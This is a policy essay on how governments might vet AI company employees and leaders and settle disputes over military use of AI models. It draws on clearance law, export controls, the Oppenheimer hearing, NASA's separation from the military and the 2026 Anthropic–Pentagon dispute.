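Even if a company holds back a model's release, an employee can copy the model before anyone has reviewed it, or tell a foreign government what the company is building. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6.

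A government worried about such cases can claim three powers: to check a person's background and tell the employer what it finds, to decide which files, models or buildings that person may enter, and to approve whoever leads the company or project. A background check may mean only an awkward interview for an honest employee. Losing access can leave a researcher unable to do their job, even if nobody fires them. The power to approve leaders affects everything the company does. In the United States, a defence agency already has some form of all three powers over companies that do classified work.

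### How a person gets a clearance

A government agency, or a contractor with classified work, must sponsor anyone who applies for a security clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for higher-level clearances, interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, does most of this work. It took over federal background checks from the civilian personnel office in 2019, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*.

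An adjudicator then weighs the file against 13 published guidelines, known as SEAD-4 after the directive that contains them. They cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money troubles, alcohol and careless handling of secrets, and each lists facts that can ease the concern. For instance, a brother in a foreign army counts against an applicant, but may count for less if the two have not spoken in years. Adjudicators must settle any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so they can refuse someone without showing that the person did anything wrong. A contractor's employee who faces refusal normally gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing and then an appeal.

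The people who run a classified programme judge whether a cleared person needs to see each secret for their work. They can therefore shut out a cleared scientist without revoking the scientist's clearance.

Only citizens can hold a full clearance, although foreign nationals with rare skills can sometimes get a limited authorisation. If the government classified frontier AI research, this rule would remove nearly all of the invented company's 240 foreign nationals from sensitive work without a separate ban.

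DCSA would also need enough staff to do the vetting. Mark Nehmer, a DCSA official, estimated that new buying rules would bring the agency about 43,000 clearance requests a year. Five developers like the hypothetical one, each with 600 people in sensitive posts, would add 3,000 requests, or about 7 per cent. Nehmer told Defense One that AI can cut parts of the process from months to hours by making "little tiny decisions" that a human analyst then reviews. An analyst who sees only the finished package may miss a small early mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name.

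### When the company needs a clearance too

A company, like its employees, must qualify for classified work. The Department of Defense issued the rules for companies in 2021 as part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, the rules turned an older manual into binding law and added duties for a firm's top official.

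Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the responsible security agency must first find that a company needs access to classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose. The process results in a facility clearance, which, despite its name, covers the whole company and not just a building.

The company then names a senior management official, who has final authority over it, and two other officers, one to run security and one to watch for insider threats. Those two must be US citizens and company employees. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the company must submit all three for investigation, along with any other key management personnel the agency decides need a clearance.

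That power to add names could matter a great deal at an AI developer, where a chief scientist may know more secrets than the chief executive. But a parallel rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian agency that licenses nuclear power plants, requires clearances only for the top official and the security officer in all cases. The board can formally exclude other key managers from classified material instead, according to the text on FindLaw. A foreign chief scientist could therefore keep the job without seeing the government's secrets, though a foreign chief executive could not.

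The agency has more power over contractors with foreign owners. If a foreign owner could influence a contractor's decisions, the contractor must sign an agreement that limits the owner's power. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its rights, but American outside directors monitor how it uses them. Under a proxy agreement, the owner gives up most of those rights to American proxy holders. Under a voting trust, it also transfers legal title to trustees whom the agency approves, as DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains.

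The agency vets the outside directors too. According to ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work: A Guide for Defense Contractors*, they must be "completely disinterested" citizens with no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and they owe a duty to the government as well as the usual duties to the firm. An archived page from DSS, DCSA's predecessor, adds that proxy holders and trustees must live in the United States and be eligible for a clearance at the company's level.

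This comes close to a military veto over who runs a private company, though civilians in a defence agency exercise it. A company that gives up classified work can still appoint anyone it likes. The hypothetical developer would lose one defence contract if it kept a chief executive whom DCSA had refused. But the reach of this power depends on how much the government classifies. If it classified frontier models, the same rules would let DCSA refuse the head of every American frontier developer, without a new law on company leadership.

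### Foreign employees and export law

Most people at AI companies do unclassified work and need no clearance, but export law can still restrict what they see. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export." For example, showing a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to China. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons under these rules.

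Chipmakers, aircraft firms and universities have long handled this with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled material and on what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, lists the elements the Commerce Department looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

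AI complicates the plan because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. An employee who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of nerve agents may receive an answer that counts as controlled technology. A log of opened documents would not include that answer, so Just Security recommends that developers record employees' questions to internal models and the answers they receive. This theory is narrower than the one behind the June letter to Anthropic because it counts only particular answers as exports, not every use of a model.

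Some employees will still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. There are exceptions for nationals of partner countries but not for Chinese nationals. The separate rules on weapons technology are stricter, and the policy under them is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A developer cannot always predict which set of rules a model's answer will fall under, so according to the article, companies will probably keep some employees out of all weapons-related tests but let them use the model for other work.

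### Anthropic's locked-out staff

The June letter replaced this person-by-person method with one rule for every foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, as Mayer Brown notes. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Foreign engineers lost access to systems they had helped build, although the complaint that led to the letter was about a jailbreak, not an employee. Any foreign national who might have helped repair the safeguards would have needed a licence to access the model.

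The lockout lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and slightly longer for Fable 5. Commerce restored the employees' access after evaluating "diversion risks" and finding the safeguards adequate, according to Axios.

Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had already floated a broader ban, which would have barred foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, and that the industry's objections kept it out of the June executive order. After the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

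The administration had taken a different approach a week before the letter. NSPM-11 directed the Department of War, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and it listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one way to help them. These companies would get background checks they could not do themselves. The memorandum does not give the agencies the power to reject an employee, but a company that depends on them for contracts may find a negative report hard to ignore.

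A ban could remove many researchers because so many come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates the share a ban would remove, since it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas. Just Security also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

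China also worries about losing these people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might give away secrets. The Information reported soon after that some employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and had handed over their passports. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, an American ban would push researchers towards a country that is trying to keep them.

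### Matching the check to the access

Just Security proposes that companies vet people according to the damage they could do. Companies would check most employees only for immigration status and against government lists of restricted people. They would review the foreign contacts of those who query unreleased models or test models for hacking or weapons knowledge. For the few who could copy raw weights or disable safeguards, vetting would resemble a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, an assessment against the government's SEAD-4 clearance factors, and continuing checks.

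The review of contacts borrows from the arms export rules, which in some cases let companies look at a person's "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of relying on nationality. Regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with government agents would raise a concern, but nationality alone would not.

Employment law makes vetting difficult. Many frontier developers are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the job candidate. A candidate who works for a foreign intelligence service could learn from it what investigators know.

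Federal law generally bars employers from turning away refugees or many permanent residents because they are not citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company that excludes foreigners out of caution is therefore in a weaker legal position than one ordered to exclude them.

The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California procedures for a few defined posts. Either change would help catch spies but make it harder for innocent employees to correct mistakes about them. A manager who receives a one-line warning from an intelligence agency cannot check it and will probably follow it, so the agency's advice would be close to a veto over access.

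### Most of the people flagged will be innocent

Suppose that three of the invented company's 600 employees in sensitive jobs are security risks, and that vetting catches two of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 597. It would then flag about 32 people, of whom about 30, or 94 per cent, would be innocent.

A flag still raises the chance that an employee is a risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 16. That justifies a closer look, and perhaps a short suspension of access to the weights, but it is a poor reason to end someone's career. If a second investigation cleared 27 of the 30 innocent people who were flagged and neither of the two real risks, the company would have five cases left to decide.

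Vetting the other 2,400 employees with the same error rate would wrongly flag another 120 people who have no access to weights or unreleased models.

A ban on foreign nationals would remove far more innocent people. How many real risks it removed would depend on who they were.

| Measure | Real risks identified or removed | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Vet all 600 | 2 of 3 | About 30 flagged |
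| Ban foreign nationals, with risk unrelated to nationality | 1.2 of 3 on average | About 239 removed |
| Ban foreign nationals, with all three risks among them | 3 of 3 | 237 removed |

The last row shows the case most favorable to a ban. Foreign governments can put pressure on their own citizens through relatives at home, so security risks may well be more common among foreign nationals than among Americans. A trained spy may also pass a background check. Several of the worst traitors in American intelligence did so for years, but they were citizens, so a ban on foreigners would not have removed them. In the last row, even if vetting caught only one of the three risks, a ban would catch two more and remove about 207 more innocent people than vetting would.

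Who a ban covers also depends on its wording. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes Alfozan as a Saudi citizen and lawful permanent resident, so a ban that used export law's definition of a foreign person would not have covered him. The same report mentions a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

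In every row of the example except the last, at least one real risk remains inside the company on average, so limiting what each employee can access is as important as vetting. Employees had warned OpenAI about employees' access for years. The Indian Express reports that anyone who could open the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would constrain a spy whom vetting had missed, without anyone having to identify the spy.

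### The Oppenheimer case

Civilians made the final decision in the best-known American dispute over a scientist's clearance. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, and by 1953 was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials had long known about his Communist friends and relatives. General Groves cleared him in 1943 over the objections of army security officers, because he thought Oppenheimer essential to the project. The civilian commission reviewed the file in 1947 and let the clearance stand.

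In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. In December the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. Nearly all of them concerned his Communist associations or a false story he had told army security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and afterwards.

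A three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the army, heard the case over about four weeks in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer had a clearance and could use the secret files, but Oppenheimer's main lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and passing reports of his talks with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an opponent of Oppenheimer.

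The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented because nearly all the damaging information had been available when the commission cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. At the end of June the commissioners voted four to one to uphold the result, a day or so before the clearance would have expired anyway. They based their main opinion on his associations and defects in his character, not on his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, dissented.

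Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022, 68 years after it was made and 55 years after Oppenheimer died. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and that its leaders had wanted to discredit him in the debate over nuclear weapons. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

Civilian control did not protect Oppenheimer. General Groves had cleared him when the project needed him, and a civilian commission revoked his clearance after his advice became unwelcome. The military might not have treated him better, since army security officers had wanted him out in 1943 and Groves told the 1954 hearing that he would not clear him under the law then in force. The procedure did more harm than the choice of supervisor, because the commission brought the charges, ran the hearing and gave the final ruling, and its chairman had opposed Oppenheimer's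 policy advice.

The same thing could happen to an AI researcher who argues for slower development or against autonomous weapons. The researcher's file might contain a real concern, such as an unreported foreign contact, that nobody considered serious until the researcher spoke out.

### Who may lead a company

No American law lets the armed forces choose the head of an AI company that does no classified work. The government has so far influenced company leaders in less formal ways.

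In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Their part-time unit, Detachment 201, advises the army on technology. The commissions put serving executives under the command of a customer that may later supervise their companies' work, though they gave the army no say over whom those companies employ. An executive with such a commission should stay out of the company's decisions about military contracts and about any release that a defence body is reviewing.

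Companies have also voluntarily recruited former officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA, according to The Straits Times. The companies can replace these people, so the appointments fall well short of giving the government authority to approve personnel.

The closest the government has come to deciding who leads a major AI firm was at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was an intelligence asset. The board accepted his resignation on November 11 and reversed its decision on November 22, according to IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'*. In between,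 the chairman told investors that the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back.

President Trump had publicly campaigned for Huang's return. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman) cites a Semafor report that the president also joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for it. Huang later testified that Vice President Vance had offered the directors access to officials who could reassure them. The board then announced that, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", it was confident that his return posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials or describe their evidence. *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben, 2026) reports that Trump called the return essential for the company and the economy.

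Huang's Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of top secret, ended in mid-November. The department had not restored it as of December 4, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance*. A congressman told CNN that the reason was unclear, and a clearance can lapse when its holder leaves the job that required it, so this does not prove that anyone judged him a risk. Still, for at least 11 days the head of the world's leading AI chip company had an assurance from unnamed senior officials but no clearance from the department responsible for vetting him.

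The officials may have been right. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Lawmakers of both parties were not satisfied. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of "willful blindness" about where the company's chips went (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

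Tatlow (2026) argues in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* that the episode tied Nvidia more closely to American security policy. The board set up a committee on national security and export control, advised by outside experts, and the company created the post of chief compliance officer. These reforms could prove useful, but Nvidia's board picks the committee's members, whereas DCSA vets the outside directors of a foreign-owned contractor.

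Political scientist Daniel Kinderman saw "crony capitalism" in the president's part in Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). A president who can persuade a board to reinstate someone could also persuade it to remove someone who had criticised the administration. The danger is greater where the officials pressing a board also control export licences, because the board has reason to fear for the company's sales if it refuses.

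### Rules for refusing a person

The vetting criteria should be public and concern conduct, contacts and the access the job requires. Nationality can be a reason to look more closely, but it should not decide the outcome. The rules should also state which posts they cover, so an agency cannot extend a check meant for 60 people who handle model weights to everyone who writes code.

A person who loses access should get written reasons. Where the evidence is secret, the government can give a summary and let a lawyer with a clearance see the rest. Britain uses such lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration and terrorism cases. They generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the client once they have seen it, so they often struggle to rebut it, but they can still point out that a file contains little evidence or describes the wrong person. The employer should keep paying the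 employee until the case is decided, since in the example above 30 of the 32 people flagged would be innocent.

People outside the agency that did the vetting should decide appeals within a fixed time. Sixty days would be reasonable at a company that finishes a model every 60 days, because an engineer who misses two or three cycles may have no job to return to. For unclassified work, the company should make the final decision about access after hearing the government's advice. For classified work, the government has to decide, as it does now.

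Security reviewers should not consider a person's lawful opinions about AI policy, military contracts or the merits of a weapon. A written rule against this will not be enough, because a reviewer who dislikes someone's opinions can usually find another reason, as the commissioners did in 1954. Officials who buy the company's models, or who have argued with the employee in public, should therefore take no part in the case. A reviewer who reopens an old file should identify what is new in it when giving reasons.

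When officials advise a board on whether a chief executive is safe to appoint, they should put the advice in writing, have a named official sign it, and state whether the agency responsible for clearances agrees. The directors would still make the choice, and Congress would know whom to question about the advice.

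## Approving missions and settling the terms of military use

Disputes over missions can arise when a defence body wants to forbid or change what a civilian project does for its own customers, or when a civilian supplier refuses to let a defence body use its product in a certain way. Resolving one kind of dispute does not resolve the other. A government could let a company sell its model to hospitals without military approval, and still object when the company limits what the army may do with a model the army has paid for.

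The United States has decades of experience with disputes over approving missions, from space flight. Disputes over the terms of military use became public in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two forbidden uses.

### How Congress divided space flight

When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the American army, navy and air force all had plans for space. In July 1958, Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA as a civilian agency and put it in charge of the country's space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or defence. Those went to the Department of Defense. The president decided who was responsible for an activity when both could claim it.

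The word "primarily" in the 1958 law made an activity's main purpose the test. This mattered because nearly every rocket of the period had some military use. The 1946 atomic law had been broader, letting a military committee claim anything related to military applications. Under the 1958 test, a bank that uses an AI model to look for flaws in its own software is on a civilian mission, no matter how much the same skill interests the NSA. Somebody would still have to rule on the NIST drone project, which aims to serve both soldiers and civilians.

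Eisenhower soon had to settle such a case. In autumn 1958 NASA asked for the army's rocket team in Huntsville, Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, and the army refused. A year later the president approved the transfer, and in July 1960 the team moved to NASA, where it developed the Saturn rockets that took astronauts to the Moon. NASA waited 21 months for the team and the army lost its hopes of a large space programme, but both accepted the result.

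The Act also set up a Civilian–Military Liaison Committee, with equal numbers from NASA and the defence side and a chairman appointed by the president. The two agencies were to use it to keep each other fully informed. If the head of either agency thought the other was hindering their agency's work, and the two heads could not agree, either could appeal to the president. The 1946 law had explicitly provided that appeal only for the armed forces.

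The committee failed because nobody on it could decide anything. Its chairman had no authority over either agency, so officials with a problem went straight to their counterparts in the other agency. In 1960 Eisenhower asked Congress to abolish the committee, and the agencies created their own board. Its two chairmen, NASA's deputy administrator and the Pentagon's head of research, could commit their organisations to what they agreed. President Johnson abolished the committee in 1965. A liaison body for AI should consist of people who run the work they discuss.

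Civilian leadership did not hold back military space work. The armed forces and intelligence agencies built spy satellites in secret, and by the early 1980s the Pentagon was spending more on space than NASA. Separating the civilian and military programmes mainly protected NASA's freedom to choose its own missions and publish what it found. That freedom had limits. In 1974 intelligence officials discovered that astronauts on the Skylab space station had photographed Groom Lake, a secret airfield in Nevada and the only place on Earth they had been ordered not to photograph. Such a narrow exclusion barely restricted the mission, whereas requiring military consent for every photograph would have put officers in charge of a civilian science programme.

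### Test pilots and the Space Shuttle

The military influenced NASA's missions mainly through the people it lent and the requirements it set. In December 1958 Eisenhower told NASA to choose its first astronauts from military test pilots, although the agency had planned to take civilian applicants too. NASA went through 508 service records, found 110 qualified men and named seven astronauts in April 1959. They remained officers but worked for NASA, which decided who flew.

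NASA gained fit, disciplined pilots who were used to dangerous machines and already held clearances, and it had its crew in about four months. But it also inherited the armed forces' admission rules. The military test pilot schools took no women, so no woman could qualify, although 13 passed a private clinic's version of the medical tests in the early 1960s. NASA accepted civilian pilots from 1962. The first American woman flew in space in 1983, 20 years after the first Soviet woman.

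The air force had a larger effect on the Space Shuttle, though it never held a veto. In the early 1970s NASA wanted money for a reusable spaceplane. The shuttle could justify its cost only if it launched nearly all American satellites, including military ones, so NASA needed the air force's support. The air force wanted a cargo bay 60 feet long and enough power to put 65,000 pounds into a low orbit. It also wanted the shuttle to be able to launch from a base in California into a polar orbit and land back there after one circuit.

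The last requirement was the hardest to meet because the Earth turns 22.5 degrees during an orbit of about 90 minutes. At the latitude of the California base, this carries the runway roughly 2,000 kilometres east, so the shuttle had to be able to glide that far sideways on its way down. The small, straight-winged design that some NASA engineers favoured could manage only a few hundred kilometres. NASA adopted large triangular wings, which meant a longer, hotter descent and a heavier heat shield.

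How much the air force is to blame for the shuttle's design is disputed. Some NASA engineers came to prefer triangular wings for other reasons, and NASA itself wanted a wide cargo bay to carry parts of a space station. But the air force paid little towards developing the shuttle, though it spent billions on a California launch site that no shuttle ever used. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the military returned to ordinary rockets. NASA kept flying the shuttle, which had been designed partly for a mission that never took place.

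A defence customer can reshape a general AI model. It might ask for a model that never refuses a military request, or one that runs on a vehicle with no connection to a data centre. The supplier should build that as a separate version, and the defence customer should pay for it, so that civilian customers such as banks and hospitals don't get a product with military requirements built into it.

On this evidence, defence bodies need to be told about projects that affect them, to keep a few specific secrets hidden, and to have an appeal to the president when a civilian agency gets in their way. They do not need a veto over a civilian project's own missions.

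### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's Claude models were already in use on classified networks. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among their uses there. Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

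In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. It enforced these limits through its contract terms and through safeguards built into Claude, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The department could negotiate over the contract terms, but it could not remove the safeguards without the company's help.

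Amodei wrote on February 26 that the department had threatened to drop Anthropic as a supplier, designate it a supply chain risk, or force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production. Anthropic had received new contract language shortly before, but said it made "virtually no progress" on either of the disputed uses (Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026)). The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

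The deadline was Friday, February 27. That day, in separate social media posts, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) that neither post cited a law. Formal letters dated March 3 followed. No American company had received such a designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

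Hegseth's announcement threatened to make military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, but according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. Anthropic sued on March 9; a California judge ruled for the company on the wider restrictions in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

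Amodei called two of the threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The threats are more compatible than he suggested, since a supplier who might withhold a product is a risk to an army that depends on it. That risk is a reason to find a second supplier, but it does not explain the use of a label that the government had reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei had also already promised to keep Claude available during any handover.

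### An elected government and a law that lags

The Pentagon's best argument is that it, not a company, should decide how the military uses AI, because companies, as Dees points out, do not answer to voters. A commander in the middle of an operation cannot stop to ask whether a lawful order breaks a supplier's terms, or wait while lawyers argue over what "autonomous" means. If one company may impose its moral limits on the military, so may the firms that supply satellite links and maps. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department set the terms.

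Amodei concedes much of this. In his statement, he accepts that the department makes military decisions and says the company has never objected to a particular operation. He argues that "lawful" is a poor guide when the law has not kept up with a technology. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Congress and the courts did not prevent this, but the labour needed to analyse the records limited the damage. If 1,000 analysts each compiled one person's profile per working day, they would need about 1,300 years to cover 330 million people. Copies of a model could do the same work in parallel, and the limit would be the cost of computing.

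Both arguments can be right, because one concerns who should set the limit and the other what it should be. Congress could satisfy both by legislating, as Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, wants it to do. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he lists the laboratory, the executive's own reading of "lawful", the courts, and Congress as candidates for drawing the line. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" in practice means whatever the department's lawyers approve, and a secret use may never reach a judge who could correct them.

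Anthropic's two refusals rest on different grounds and should be treated differently. The refusal on weapons is mostly about engineering. Amodei says that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and that the department turned down an offer of joint research. A limit based on reliability should come with a test for lifting it, and the department is entitled to dispute that test. The refusal on surveillance is about political values, so a better model would strengthen the company's objection.

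Whether a company's refusal amounts to a veto depends on the number of suppliers. When Claude was the only model on the classified cloud, a refusal by Anthropic nearly amounted to a veto for the whole country. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. With that many suppliers, one company can decline a use without stopping it. If all eight declined the same use, the government could build its own model or ask Congress to compel them, and either would make the issue public.

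### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes some of the contract's text, so readers can compare it with the company's promises.

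The contract allows the system to be used for "all lawful purposes", but says it will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The protection therefore depends on what those rules require. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets.

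OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the terms. The testing requirement clearly does so, because it cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the published sentence about human control is undated.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the model in the cloud, surrounds it with its own safety software, including classifiers it can update, and has engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. It does not put the model on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI concludes that its model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require running it on an edge device. Keeping the model in the cloud is an obstacle to using it in a drone that has lost its radio link. It is less of an obstacle for a drone that stays connected, or for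 a system in which the cloud model draws up a list of targets and other machines attack them.

OpenAI got further than Anthropic had in negotiating limits on surveillance. The first published terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An amendment on March 2 prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", a practice Amodei had used as an example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow the collection of data on Americans that a search picks up by accident. But the Pentagon had accepted a written limit on something the law allows three days after breaking with Anthropic, so its objection to companies setting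 limits was evidently not absolute.

### Seven months to remove Claude

Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Pentagon staff kept using Anthropic's models for intelligence and in military operations, according to BBC reporting in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The August deadline passed, and in September officials planned to have all classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On October 5, the department said it had stopped using Claude.

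Part of the difficulty was that Claude was deeply integrated into Maven, a platform that the software company Palantir runs to organise the Pentagon's intelligence and other data. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such models "are not just plug and play".

The department is unlikely to have kept Claude running through a war if it believed the model might sabotage its work. The slow withdrawal fits better with the other explanation, that the department objected to the supplier's terms but could not yet do without the product. A right to cancel is also of little use when leaving takes seven months. A buyer that wants to be able to leave should run a second model on some of the same work from the start and practise switching to it.

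### The June memorandum

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's side of the dispute into policy for all national security agencies. It requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. As written, the approval condition may apply only to modifications, in which case no company could keep the ability to disable a system, even with the government's consent. The fact sheet applies the condition to disabling and degrading too.

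The rule covers what a company is able to do, so a promise not to do it may not be enough. OpenAI's arrangement is hard to reconcile with the rule because OpenAI prevents a use whenever one of its classifiers blocks a request. Taken literally, the memorandum requires the department to renegotiate those terms or approve them in advance. Refusals trained into the model itself raise the same problem.

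As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency may terminate a contract for default or for convenience. Termination for default treats the company as having failed and can leave it liable for the cost of a replacement. If the agency terminates for convenience, the government generally pays for the work done. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern or who hears the company's side.

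The phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in the memorandum. A company that openly excludes a use before it signs has not disabled anything, and the agency can buy elsewhere. Yet an agency could treat repeated insistence on such exclusions as a pattern, and the Council on Foreign Relations, which published Nguyen and Horowitz's assessments, summarises the memorandum that way. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the policies will become contract requirements, which would at least require someone to write down what the policies mean.

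Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. An agency can therefore lawfully get a model from a disfavoured company, but the company may lose that customer within a year.

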